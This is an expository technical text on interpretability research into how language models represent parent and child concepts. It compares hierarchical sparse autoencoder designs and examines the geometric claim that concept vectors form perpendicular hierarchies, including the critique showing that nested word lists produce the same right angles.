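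The meta-latents explained about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, whereas the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions. A dictionary trained on random vectors would do somewhat better, but 55% is still strong evidence that the latents have parts in common. The decompositions into meta-latents are only approximate, since nearly half the variance remains unexplained.

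Leask and colleagues tested whether meta-latents made sense as parts of a latent by giving GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking it to pick the matching latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, while guessing would give 20%. The four wrong options were random latents, so one informative meta-latent, such as "sports", would often have been enough to find the right answer. Choosing between similar latents, such as rugby, cricket and hockey, would be a harder test of whether the meta-latents describe the whole latent.

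They also compared the meta-latents with the latents of smaller SAEs trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Many meta-latents closely matched a latent in an SAE with 3,072 latents. When they replaced each meta-latent's decoder direction with the most similar one from an SAE of about the same size and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Narrow latents in the large SAE are therefore approximately sums of broader latents that a small SAE finds independently. This comparison is better evidence than the labels because it doesn't depend on a language model's descriptions.

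A meta-SAE might also recover parent concepts that the first SAE has absorbed. For example, five weekday latents could each be the sum of a shared "weekday" direction and their own refinement of equal length, with the shared direction and the refinements all perpendicular to one another. Any two latents would then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and a single "weekday" meta-latent would capture half of each one's squared length. Chanin and colleagues hope that work on meta-SAEs will lead to a remedy for absorption. But a meta-SAE also has to use few latents, so absorption could happen again at the next level.

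### Does splitting come from the model or the dictionary?

Shafran and colleagues interpret the merging of features in recursive SNMF as the reverse of feature splitting. Their narrow features for JavaScript and Python merge into one for programming, and they argue that a model builds such related features by reusing groups of neurons. If so, when a large SAE splits "programming" into languages, the split reflects how the model composes these features.

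Leask and colleagues emphasise the training objective. Enlarging the SAE changes the list of apparent concepts, even though GPT-2 Small stays the same. They conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features and researchers should choose a size to suit the task. This also makes the number of levels in a tree of latents the researcher's choice, much like the rank of a factorisation.

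The colour example shows why splitting isn't sufficient evidence of a hierarchy. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of equal length, a latent that combines them has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, which passes the 0.7 threshold even if colour and shape occur independently.

Absorption affects the same comparison. A "Monday" latent that contains only Monday's refinement has a similarity of 0 with a pure "weekday" latent and counts as novel, but if it has absorbed an equally long "weekday" direction, the similarity is 0.71 and it counts as a version of "weekday", even though the model's activations are the same. If hedging has also mixed some of Monday's refinement into the small SAE's latent, in the proportion of 0.24 from the example above, the similarity rises from 0.71 to 0.85. How closely related a family of latents looks therefore depends on how the two SAEs divide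 up the same vectors.

However, the sparsity penalty can't fully explain absorption. In the derivation, the child latent takes over the parent direction because the activation already contains it. If Monday's activation had no component in common with those of the other weekdays, one latent could reconstruct it at full strength, and including a "weekday" direction would only increase the error. The experiment with "short" is therefore evidence that the model itself adds directions together, since the activation contained a "starts with S" direction that the model used to answer. But that experiment concerns spelling, so it doesn't show that the activation for "Monday" contains a "weekday" direction.

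SNMF provides some further evidence that the sparsity penalty doesn't explain all related features. It doesn't penalise the number of features a token uses, so it lacks the incentive that causes absorption in SAEs. Its groups of related features must have another source, possibly shared neurons, although the choice of ranks also affects them. Leask and colleagues studied the residual stream, which sums contributions from many layers, so their splits don't show whether the same neurons in any one layer produce the related latents.

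Retraining an SAE only partly tests whether a split comes from the model. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94% of the latents had a close counterpart. But two SAEs with the same size and sparsity penalty could both learn "blue square" because of those shared settings, so their agreement doesn't show that the model represents it as one concept. Varying the size and the penalty separately would be a more informative test.

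It is also unclear how much of this structure comes from the training text. "Towards Monosemanticity", the Anthropic paper that first described splitting, reports an SAE trained on a model whose weights had been shuffled. Many of its latents responded to single tokens, and others had no clear meaning, which suggests that the structure in trained models doesn't come from the text alone. But that comparison concerned individual latents. A similar test for families of latents would require counting how many convincing parents and children appear in the shuffled model.

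A direct test for weekdays could follow the design of the experiment with "short". A researcher would train a probe for "weekday" on Tuesday to Friday, with Saturday and Sunday as the contrast, and remove the probe's direction from the "Monday" latent. If the model then got worse at tasks that depend on Monday being a weekday, such as deciding whether an office is open, but could still name the day after Monday, the parent component would be part of the model's own representation, whatever the size of the SAE.

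## Sparse autoencoders designed to learn parent and child features

Several newer SAEs arrange their latents in levels during training, so researchers don't have to look for levels afterwards. They generally aim to keep broad latents active on narrower cases, and some do this far better than flat SAEs, which have no levels. But training that requires parent latents will produce them even if the model has no parent concepts, so a learned tree is weak evidence of nested concepts until it passes further tests.

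### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named their design after Russian nesting dolls. It takes the same activations as a flat SAE but puts its latents in a fixed order. The first latents form a small dictionary, which is part of a larger one, and so on up to the full size. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation x without using any latents outside it:

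L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖² + αL_aux

Here x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the smallest dictionary and x̂ₙ the one from the full dictionary. The last term helps prevent latents from going permanently unused. In the main experiment, the five dictionaries had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 latents therefore affected all five errors, while the last 34,816 affected only one.

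Requiring the small dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own removes much of the incentive for absorption. In the previous section's example, the activation is p for the parent alone and p + c for the child, where p and c are perpendicular unit vectors. Suppose the parent latent is in the small dictionary and the child latent is only in the large one. If the child latent absorbs the parent, the parent latent doesn't fire when the child occurs, so the small dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the parent latent does fire, the small dictionary misses only c and its squared error is 1. Absorption still lets the large dictionary use one fewer active latent, but it now adds 1 to the loss every time the child occurs.

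The small dictionary can't represent every concept, so training fills it with the latents that reduce the error most across the whole text. These often represent broad concepts, which occur frequently. But a latent for a common word could reduce the error more than one for a rare category, so the latents in the small dictionary aren't necessarily broad.

The loss also doesn't link latents to each other. A Matryoshka SAE has levels, but it doesn't assign latent 40,000 a parent among the first 2,048. Researchers have to add the links afterwards, usually by checking which latents fire on the same tokens. Bussmann and colleagues drew trees this way for flat SAEs of increasing size. Some latents had several possible parents, but the drawings show only the strongest one, which makes the data look more tree-like than they are.

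### Less absorption, slightly worse reconstruction

Bussmann and colleagues first trained SAEs on a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. A flat SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a flat SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a separate latent for each name, but its latent for female words fired on both names too.

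They then compared Matryoshka SAEs with six flat designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The table shows the comparison with BatchTopK, a flat SAE that keeps a fixed average number of latents active. The first three rows are for SAEs with 65,536 latents, about 40 of them active per token, and the last is for SAEs with 36,864 latents.

| Measure | Matryoshka | Flat (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
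| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance of activations explained | 70% | 72% |
| Variance of decoder directions explained by a meta-SAE | 42% | 55% |

The last row shows that Matryoshka latents have fewer parts in common, as expected if each parent direction has its own latent instead of being repeated in all its children. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations slightly less accurately than flat SAEs. When Bussmann and colleagues replaced Gemma's activations with the reconstructions, its predictions were about as good as with flat SAEs, especially when many latents were active.

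The probing test used 35 yes-or-no questions about professions, sentiment, language, code and news. For each question, a classifier was trained on the single most informative latent. Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK SAEs at every sparsity level, and beat all the other designs when few latents were active.

Two further tests concerned concept erasure. In one, the researchers trained a classifier on data in which profession and gender always went together, such as nurses who were all women. They then switched off the gender latents and checked whether the classifier could still identify professions. In the other, they switched off the latents for one class and measured whether this affected only that class's classifier. Matryoshka SAEs did better than all six flat designs on both tests. Both tests measure changes in classifiers trained on activations, not in the text Gemma writes, so they show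 that the latents separate concepts well but don't show that Gemma uses the same parent features.

The advantage may also depend on the task. On a model trained only on chess games, where researchers know which board features to look for, Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as flat ones, and slightly worse when many latents were active. The absorption test uses the first letters of words, so the difference between 0.05 and 0.49 was measured on spelling, not on categories such as "weekday".

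How strongly a Matryoshka SAE separates parent and child features depends partly on its number of nested dictionaries. A flat SAE is a Matryoshka SAE with a single dictionary, so Bussmann and colleagues could move gradually between the two designs. With three dictionaries instead of five, absorption rose and the reconstructions preserved Gemma's predictions better. With ten, absorption was slightly lower than with five, but the reconstructions preserved Gemma's predictions less well and the latents were harder to interpret. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested loss also doesn't guarantee that the same latents will recur in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

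### A small dictionary inside every parent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the links into the SAE. Each top-level latent has its own small dictionary of children, which the SAE opens only when the parent fires. The reconstruction adds up the contributions of all active parents j:

x̂ = Σⱼ ( zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ SAEⱼ(Vⱼx) )

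The first part is the parent's direction dⱼ, multiplied by how strongly the parent fires. For the second part, the matrix Vⱼ reduces the activation to four or eight numbers. A small SAE with 16 or 64 child latents reconstructs those numbers using only the child that fires most strongly, and the matrix Uⱼ converts the result back to full size. The activation for "corgi" would be a "dog" direction plus whatever sets corgis apart from other dogs. Earlier work on the geometry of concept hierarchies inspired this form.

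The main part of the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + 0.1‖x − x̂_parents‖²

where x̂_parents is the reconstruction from the parents alone. The second term encourages parents to represent something themselves, instead of only selecting which children to use. Muchane and colleagues added two small penalties, one on active latents and one on overlap between parents, but found that neither was necessary for interpretable levels.

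In this design, each parent has only one level below it, so a "day" parent could have seven children, but no "weekday" level could fit in between. The number of dimensions in the children's space also limits what the SAE can represent. If the seven days differ from their average in equal and unrelated ways, these differences span six dimensions, and a four-dimensional space can capture at most two thirds of their variance. For twelve months, the differences would span eleven dimensions, and the same space could capture at most 36%. Days or months arranged in a circle need only two dimensions, so this SAE can fit them more easily than unrelated children.

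Muchane and colleagues trained their hierarchical SAE on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed the activations better than a flat SAE with the same number of top-level latents, but it also had more capacity. A version with about 16,000 parents and 16 children per parent has more than 270,000 latents. It uses up to 64 of them per token (32 parents and 32 children), compared with 32 in the flat SAE. This extra capacity could explain the better reconstruction even if the children were unrelated to their parents.

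Muchane and colleagues also found less absorption in the first-letter test and better agreement between languages. They translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, and compared the eight strongest latents at the last token of each version. The table shows the average number of latents shared out of eight, calculated from the number they report as different.

| Languages | Hierarchical SAE | Flat SAE |
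|---|---|---|
| English and French | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| English and Spanish | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| English and German | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| French and Spanish | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| French and German | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Spanish and German | 4.3 | 3.4 |

This suggests that the hierarchical SAE has fewer duplicate latents for the same concept in different languages, but it is little evidence of whether the children belong under their parents. The evidence for that consists of examples. A "marriage" latent has children for engagement, divorce and marriage, and one for question words has children for "what", "where" and "who". An "airport" latent has children for American airports, the word "airport" and airport size, while a "Bay Area" latent has one for Stanford. "What" is a kind of question word, but Stanford is a place within the Bay Area and divorce is the end of a marriage. The SAE seems to group whatever varies within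 a context, including kinds, parts and associated topics.

When the researchers applied their design to Gemma's unembedding vectors, the selected child feature usually fired too weakly to matter. They found meaningful features only after rescaling the vectors to vary equally in every direction, so the hierarchy a researcher finds can depend on how they prepare the data.

### When a child fires only with its parent

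Both the trees of Bussmann and colleagues and the hierarchical SAE rely on the idea that a parent should be active whenever its child is. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, call this activation coverage:

coverage = (tokens on which both latents fire) / (tokens on which the child fires)

A pair passes if its coverage exceeds a chosen threshold. Cao and colleagues show that this isn't enough to identify a parent and child, using an example from the middle layers of GPT-2 Small. One latent responded mainly to expressions of time, such as "weekdays", "today" and "morning". It covered a latent for "Monday", but also one for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent fired only weakly on the political words, but coverage counts any activation above zero.

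Very active latents cause a similar problem. Another latent fired on about 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning, but it had perfect coverage of many narrower latents, so it would look like the parent of all of them.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to recognise the tokens on which the child fires, and take its direction d* as the child's concept. The pair's score is the lower of two cosine similarities:

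S = min(d*·d_child, d*·d_parent)

Here d_child and d_parent are the decoder directions of the two latents. The score is high only if both directions help to reconstruct the child's concept. It was high when the time latent was paired with "Monday" and much lower when it was paired with the political words.

The reconstruction condition also fails by itself. The latent for "Monday" matched the time latent less closely than it matched a latent that fired on "Mon" and "Poly" and seemed to represent numerical prefixes. By similarity alone, "Monday" would be a child of "numerical prefix". Coverage is also needed, because the prefix latent doesn't cover the uses of "Monday" as broadly as a time latent does. The time and "Monday" pair is only a fragment of a calendar tree, with no level for weekdays. Cao and colleagues found it by searching for coverage, not by following the links of the learned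 tree.

The Tree SAE enforces both conditions during training. Each latent either has one parent in an earlier layer of the SAE or is attached directly to the root, and a gate sets the latent to zero whenever its parent is off. The main loss has the same form as that of a Matryoshka SAE, so the first layer must reconstruct the language model's activation on its own, the first two layers must reconstruct it together, and so on.

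Cao and colleagues use a simplified case with one parent and one child to argue that this loss prevents unrelated pairs. Let Sp and Sc be the similarities of the parent's and child's decoder directions with the child's concept. If the two decoder directions are nearly perpendicular, the losses are approximately

ordinary SAE: 1 − Sp² − Sc²

two-layer Tree SAE: 2 − 2Sp² − Sc²

With an unrelated parent (Sp = 0, Sc = 1), the ordinary loss is 0, its minimum, but the Tree SAE's loss is 1, which discourages such pairs. However, the Tree SAE's loss falls to 0 only if Sp = 1 and Sc = 0, which means that the parent represents the child's concept entirely and the child contributes nothing. If the two share the concept equally, the loss is 0.5. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. In practice, a parent probably stays broad because several children share it, but their derivation includes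 only one child.

The number of children a parent has also depends on the training error. At regular intervals, the procedure moves unused children to parents with a large accumulated loss. If two parents have losses of 90 and 30 and there are four children to distribute, the first gets three and the second gets one. A parent can therefore have many children because it fires often or reconstructs poorly, even if its concept has few natural subdivisions.

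In the main experiment, the SAEs had 24,576 latents and reconstructed activations from GPT-2 Small. Tree SAEs scored about the same as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and reconstructed the activations better than both Matryoshka and flat SAEs. They also had far more parent and child pairs in which both decoder directions ranked among the five closest to the child's probe. But the loss promotes this same condition, so the result mainly shows that the training worked. Some pairs in the learned tree still did not meet the condition.

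Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, which Cao and colleagues take as evidence that the children represent different cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, in the sparsest two-layer version, only about 6 of the 18,432 second-layer latents are active on a token, so two unrelated latents would rarely fire together either.

### Extracting one latent at a time

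Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, leave the dictionary without levels but change how the SAE selects its latents. A flat SAE calculates all of them at once from the activation. Their SAE uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that works in steps:

1. Start with the whole activation as the unexplained part.
2. Choose the latent whose decoder direction has the largest dot product with the unexplained part.
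3. Add that amount of the latent to the reconstruction and subtract it from the unexplained part.
4. Repeat until the chosen number of steps is reached.

The remainder after each step is perpendicular to the latent just used, so removing a parent should make its child easier to find if their directions are perpendicular. Researchers can also use more latents after training without making the reconstruction worse, because the error never rises from one step to the next.

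Costa and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with eleven parent concepts and nine child concepts. Three of the parents had three children each. Flat SAEs absorbed parents into their children. The Matryoshka SAE separated the two levels but gave children of the same parent directions that pointed partly away from each other. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the levels and the similarities between siblings, unless the siblings were too similar.

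Costa and colleagues ran their main tests on vision and vision-language models, where matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations better than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. When Cao and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 Small, it again gave the best reconstruction, but it showed more absorption and splitting than a flat SAE, and its latents were harder to interpret.

The example with p and c suggests a reason. Suppose the dictionary has one latent for p and another that points along p + c. Their dot products with the child's activation are 1 and 1.41, so matching pursuit chooses the combined latent first. That latent explains the whole activation, so the parent latent doesn't fire. Choosing latents one at a time can therefore preserve absorption once a combined latent exists. Costa and colleagues present their SAE as a way to test an assumption about how models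 arrange concepts, and warn that it may work poorly for flat or entangled concepts.

### Testing a tree that the SAE had to produce

The gate in a Tree SAE lets a latent under the "time" parent learn only from tokens on which that parent fires. The latent will therefore probably come to represent something about those tokens, so the parent having children isn't evidence of subcategories. The same is true of the hierarchical SAE, whose children could also divide up a continuous range of activations, like the latents that each cover an arc of a circle, without representing separate subcategories.

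Reconstruction is a better test if the SAEs have the same capacity. A Tree SAE's gates restrict which latents can fire together, yet it reconstructs GPT-2's activations better than a flat SAE of the same size. But a gate can also make the encoder more flexible, because a "Monday" latent can respond to weaker signals if the gate has already excluded most tokens unrelated to time. A fairer baseline would be a Tree SAE with the same gates but fixed, randomly assigned parents. Its children would also adapt to their parents, so if the learned links did better than the random ones, that would be evidence that latents in GPT-2 depend on each other in particular ways. Those dependencies could still reflect topics or spelling patterns instead of categories.

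Researchers could test whether the parent-child links reflect categories by comparing them with a taxonomy not used in training, such as WordNet. The main experiments on these SAEs don't include this comparison. Days of the week would be a useful small test for a Tree SAE with several layers. If repeated training runs put the latents for Monday to Friday under one parent and those for Saturday and Sunday under another, the split would be hard to explain by chance or by the days being evenly spaced on a circle.

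Interventions could show whether the language model uses the parent, but the gates make the results easy to misread. If a researcher switches off the "time" latent in a Tree SAE, the gate also switches off any "Monday" latent below it. GPT-2 may then stop producing "Monday" even if it represents Monday independently of time. A cleaner intervention would subtract only the parent's direction from the activation and leave the child's contribution in place, similar to the test suggested above for a "Monday" latent that has absorbed "weekday".

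## Parent and child concepts as perpendicular directions

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe, Yibo Jiang and Victor Veitch ask what the vector for "animal" must be like if adding it to a model makes animal words more likely and changes nothing else. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025), they prove that under this requirement, a child concept's vector is its parent's vector plus a refinement perpendicular to the parent's. They find such right angles for hundreds of concepts in Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B. But nested lists of random words also produce right angles, so the paper's better evidence for hierarchy is that related categories have similar vectors.

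### From steering to right angles

The theory covers only the model's last step, which computes the logits from the final vector. Adding a vector a to the final vector raises the logit of token y by a·g(y), where g(y) is the token's unembedding vector after a rescaling explained below.

If a represents "animal", it should make animal words more likely without changing the relative probability of mammals and birds. "Dog" and "parrot" must then rise by the same amount, and so must any other two animal words. All the remaining words must also change by one common amount, which a shift of the origin sets to zero. Park, Choe and colleagues use this to give the vector a length as well as a direction, chosen so that

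a·g(y) = ‖a‖² for every animal word, and 0 for every other word

A vector m for "mammal" has the same property for mammal words. Suppose that m is also an average of the vectors of mammal words, possibly a weighted one. Every mammal is an animal, so each of these words has a dot product of ‖a‖² with a, and so does their average. Therefore a·m = ‖a‖², and subtracting a·a gives

a·(m − a) = 0

The published proof doesn't require m to be an average. It shows that adding m − a moves probability from other animals to mammals. It then concludes that a must be perpendicular to m − a, because adding a must not change the probability of mammals relative to other animals. This last step depends on how we measure angles.

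The result is a stricter form of the addition claim, Monday = weekday + r, with r perpendicular to "weekday". Parent and child are not perpendicular to each other. If the refinement is as long as the parent, their cosine similarity is 0.71. The theorem also covers differences between concepts:

- "Animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "bird" and "mammal".
- The difference between "animal" and "plant" is perpendicular to the difference between "bird" and "mammal".
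- The step from "organism" to "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal".

In the proof, one concept is the child of another if its words are a subset of the other's. The proof does not depend on what the words mean, so the theorem applies to any nested word lists for which such vectors exist.

### Whitening

The model's output probabilities don't determine the angles between unembedding vectors. If we multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix and apply the inverse transpose to the final vector, the probabilities stay the same, but the angles can change.

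Park, Choe and colleagues want a matrix that makes two concepts perpendicular if they can vary freely, such as the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes. They estimate this matrix by whitening:

g(y) = Σ^(−1/2)(γ(y) − μ)

Here γ(y) is the original unembedding vector, μ is the average unembedding vector over the vocabulary, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how these vectors spread in different directions. After whitening, the spread is the same in every direction.

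Suppose the vocabulary spreads three times as far along the first axis as along the second. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 3, which gives the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1).

In Gemma, the differences between child and parent were perpendicular to the parent only when the researchers whitened the vectors as well as centring them. It therefore matters whether there are independent reasons to whiten. The requirement about freely varying concepts specifies only which pairs must be perpendicular, so a method that made almost everything perpendicular would also satisfy it.

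*Concepts Whisper* (2026) reports a test of whether whitening makes it easier to match a model's representations of one language with those of another, as it should if whitening reveals how the model separates concepts. Across 17 models and four language pairs, the directions from the unembedding covariance did not measurably improve the match compared with randomised directions of the same spectrum. This weakens the general case for whitening, although the test didn't involve concept hierarchies.

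### Estimating a vector for each WordNet entry

Park, Choe and colleagues made a word list for each WordNet entry, which is a group of synonyms. Each list included the entry's own words and those of every entry below it, along with their plurals, verb tenses and versions with and without capitals. They kept entries with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun entries and 364 verb entries. "Weekday" probably has too few, because the names of the five days give only 20 forms even with plurals and lower-case spellings.

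The simplest estimate of a concept's vector is the average of its words' whitened vectors. The researchers instead used a variant of linear discriminant analysis:

direction = Σ_w⁺μ_w, scaled to length 1

Here μ_w is the average of the concept's words, Σ_w is their covariance matrix, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which exists even when a matrix has no ordinary inverse. The concept vector is this direction multiplied by its dot product with μ_w. Nava and Wyart (2026) explain in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that the formula gives a direction along which the words' average is large compared with their spread. For "animal", it gives less weight to directions in which birds and mammals differ. If the words spread equally in all directions, the concept vector is the plain average.

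This estimator favours the result the theorem predicts. It searches for a direction along which all animal words have the same projection, which is the condition that implies the right angle. Such a direction exists for almost any list of words, whatever they mean. If 500 token vectors in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions are linearly independent, some vector has the same dot product with all of them. A good fit to the words used for estimation is therefore weak evidence, and held-out words provide a better test.

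### Tests in Gemma and LLaMA-3

Park, Choe and colleagues ran that test by estimating each vector from 70% of the concept's words and scoring the other 30%. The score is a·g(y)/‖a‖², which should be 1 for words that belong to the concept and 0 for words that don't. For most noun concepts in Gemma, the left-out words scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words to destroy any link between vectors and meaning, the left-out words scored close to 0.

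They also measured the cosine between each parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors. It was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy, as the theorem predicts. They found largely the same patterns for verbs and in LLaMA-3-8B.

In a third test, on steering, the researchers added the difference between two parent concepts, scaled to length 1, to the final vector. They measured how this changed the logit difference between words from the two parents, and the logit difference between words from two child concepts, which should not be affected. The table shows mean changes, with standard deviations in brackets.

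| Added difference | Change between parents | Child concepts | Change between children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 (1.17) | Mammal and reptile | −0.06 (1.22) |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 (1.11) | Crystal and food | 0.38 (1.54) |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 (0.95) | Athlete and player | −0.15 (1.14) |

On average, the added vector has a large effect on the parents and almost none on the children, as the control claim requires. But the test didn't require Gemma to generate any text. The changes are dot products between the added vector and the unembedding vectors, so they are the same in every context. The researchers also estimated the concept vectors from the complete word lists, so the large changes between parents partly reflect how well the estimator fits its own data.

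The averages for the children are small, but the changes for individual words are larger. Along any direction of length 1, the difference between two random words from the whitened vocabulary has a standard deviation of about 1.41. The differences between mammal and reptile words vary nearly as much, with a standard deviation of 1.22. A change of 1.22 multiplies the odds between two words by about 3.4, so "dog" and "lizard" are not animals to exactly the same degree.

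### Categories as polytopes

Some concepts have several alternatives. For example, an animal can be a mammal, bird, fish or reptile. Park, Choe and colleagues represent such a concept as a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are the vectors of the alternatives. Three alternatives give a triangle and four give a tetrahedron.

The alternatives provably form a simplex if the model can give them any combination of probabilities. A simplex with k corners spans k − 1 dimensions. If three alternatives were on one line, shifting the representation along that line could not raise the probability of one without changing the relative probabilities of the other two. In a triangle, a shift perpendicular to one side and toward the opposite corner makes that corner's alternative more likely and leaves the relative probabilities of the other two unchanged. By the hierarchy theorem, the triangle for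 mammals, birds and fish is also perpendicular to the direction for "animal".

Under this account, the seven days of the week would need six dimensions, whereas the circles that Engels and colleagues found use only two. These results don't contradict each other, because the circles are in the activations of earlier layers and the polytopes are in the output vectors. But if the output vectors of the days varied only within the plane of a circle, the model couldn't make Monday more likely without changing the relative probabilities of the other six days.

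In plots of Gemma's vectors, words for mammals, birds and fish cluster near separate corners. For these plots, the researchers used word lists from ChatGPT-4 that they had checked by hand, because WordNet divides animals into less familiar groups such as chordates.

### The objection from random words

Satvik Golechha, Lucius Bushnaq and three colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that these patterns would appear in almost any data. They ran the original code on five lists of about a hundred unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The same right angles and simplices appeared in those plots and in plots of the animal words made with a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

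In 2,048 dimensions, any set of up to 2,049 random vectors will almost certainly form a simplex, so finding one is not evidence of semantic structure. That space also has ample room for the right angles. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026), which builds in both conditions by design, derives a minimum of L + b − 1 dimensions for a tree with L levels and b branches at each fork. For WordNet, with a depth of 14 and at most 25 branches, the minimum is 38.

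Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues also tested lists of emotion words. Words for joy had projections near zero on the "sadness" vector, although one might expect negative projections for opposites. The hierarchical account can explain this. If joy is "emotion" plus a refinement and sadness is "emotion" minus the same refinement, the two vectors are perpendicular when "emotion" and the refinement are perpendicular and equally long. The random word lists are a more serious problem for this account because they share no parent concept.

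The critics attribute the right angles to whitening and high dimension. Whitening can make all of a model's token vectors perpendicular only if the model has at least as many dimensions as tokens. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be perpendicular. But random directions in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with cosines typically about 1/√2048, or 0.02.

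Whitening imposes the same average on a trained vocabulary. If all token vectors have the same length after whitening, the root-mean-square cosine over all pairs is 0.02, whatever the model has learned. But that average covers about 33 billion pairs, so the vectors of a few hundred bird words can still point in similar directions. Whitening therefore doesn't guarantee that related concepts are perpendicular.

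High dimension alone also doesn't produce the right angle in the theorem, which is between the parent vector and the child vector minus the parent vector. If a parent p and a child c are unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between c − p and p is −0.71, because subtracting p leaves a vector that points partly away from p. The critics' explanation also requires the child's words to be among the parent's words.

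### How nested lists produce right angles

Suppose every word has its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others. A parent has N words, and n of them also belong to its child. If we represent each concept by the plain average of its words, then

p·p = N/N² = 1/N

c·p = n/(nN) = 1/N

Since c·p equals p·p, (c − p)·p = 0. The difference between the child vector c and the parent vector p is therefore exactly perpendicular to p, whatever the words mean.

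The toy model with seven perpendicular days would pass this test too. The average of Monday to Friday minus the average of all seven days is perpendicular to the average of all seven, and the same is true for an arbitrary group such as Monday, Thursday and Saturday. The days in either group share no component beyond what averaging creates.

If we estimate the parent from N words and the child from n different words, the averages have no words in common and c·p = 0. Then

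cos(c − p, p) = −√(n/(N + n))

For a child with 10 words and a parent with 100, this is about −0.30. The right angle in this example therefore comes from using the same words twice.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues make a similar argument with six letters as tokens and invented categories, but they mistakenly add the letters' vectors instead of averaging them. For a category of three letters and a child category with one of those letters, adding gives a dot product of 1 − 3 = −2, while averaging gives the 0 they intended.

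Nested lists also affect the plots. In a comment published with the critique, a reader points out that the "animal" vector was estimated partly from the mammal words, so these words will score highly on both "animal" and "mammal". The reader also says that the code removes the "animal" component from the plot's vertical axis, which makes the axes perpendicular whether or not the original vectors were.

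### Shuffled vectors and split word lists

Park, Choe and colleagues respond to this problem in the ICLR version with several controls. One replaces each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosine is then far from 0, which they take as evidence that high dimension alone can't explain the right angles. They are correct, but nested word lists could still explain them, because a random parent's words usually don't include the child's.

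Another control shuffles the unembedding vectors among the words but keeps the lists nested. With the complete lists, the cosines are again close to 0. The researchers acknowledge that set inclusion can produce this result, and they derive it for random vectors in an appendix.

They therefore drew 70% of the words separately for each concept, so that the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosines stayed close to 0 with the original vectors but fell to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors. The researchers conclude that the right angles do reflect meaning.

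The samples still overlap, because a word in the child's sample has a 70% chance of being in the parent's sample too. For perpendicular unit vectors and plain averages, the expected cosine is about −0.3/√(N/n − 0.4), where N and n are the sizes of the complete parent and child lists.

| Child's share of the parent's words | Same words | Separate 70% samples | No words in common |
|---|---|---|---|
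| 10% | 0 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| 25% | 0 | −0.16 | −0.45 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.24 | −0.58 |

(The last column uses a parent sample as large as the complete parent list.)

Under this simple model, a value of −0.2 corresponds to a child with about 38% of its parent's words, which roughly accounts for the shuffled result. The model also implies that the control is least informative when a child has a small share of its parent's words. If a child has a tenth of them, meaningless data would give −0.10, which is hard to distinguish from a real value near 0. Parent and child samples with no words in common would separate the two cases better.

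The original vectors behave differently from the shuffled ones, and the test with left-out words suggests why. If all animal words share a component, two samples of them have nearly the same average, so the result is close to that for nested lists. The split test therefore confirms that a concept's words have something in common, but it adds little evidence that the parent and child directions are perpendicular.

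### Would an arbitrary parent pass?

None of these tests can distinguish a real parent from an arbitrary union of real categories. Suppose "bird" and "tool" have vectors b and t of equal length, and we invent a parent, "bird or tool", with equally many words from each. Its average is p = (b + t)/2, so

(b − p)·p = (b − t)·(b + t)/4 = (‖b‖² − ‖t‖²)/4 = 0

The difference between the vector for "bird" (b) and the vector for the invented parent (p) is perpendicular to p. Splitting the word lists would change little, because separate samples of words for the same concept have similar averages. Left-out words would also score 1 on average, because b·p and t·p both equal ‖p‖², where t is the vector for "tool". The invented parent passes every test except a comparison of its children with each other.

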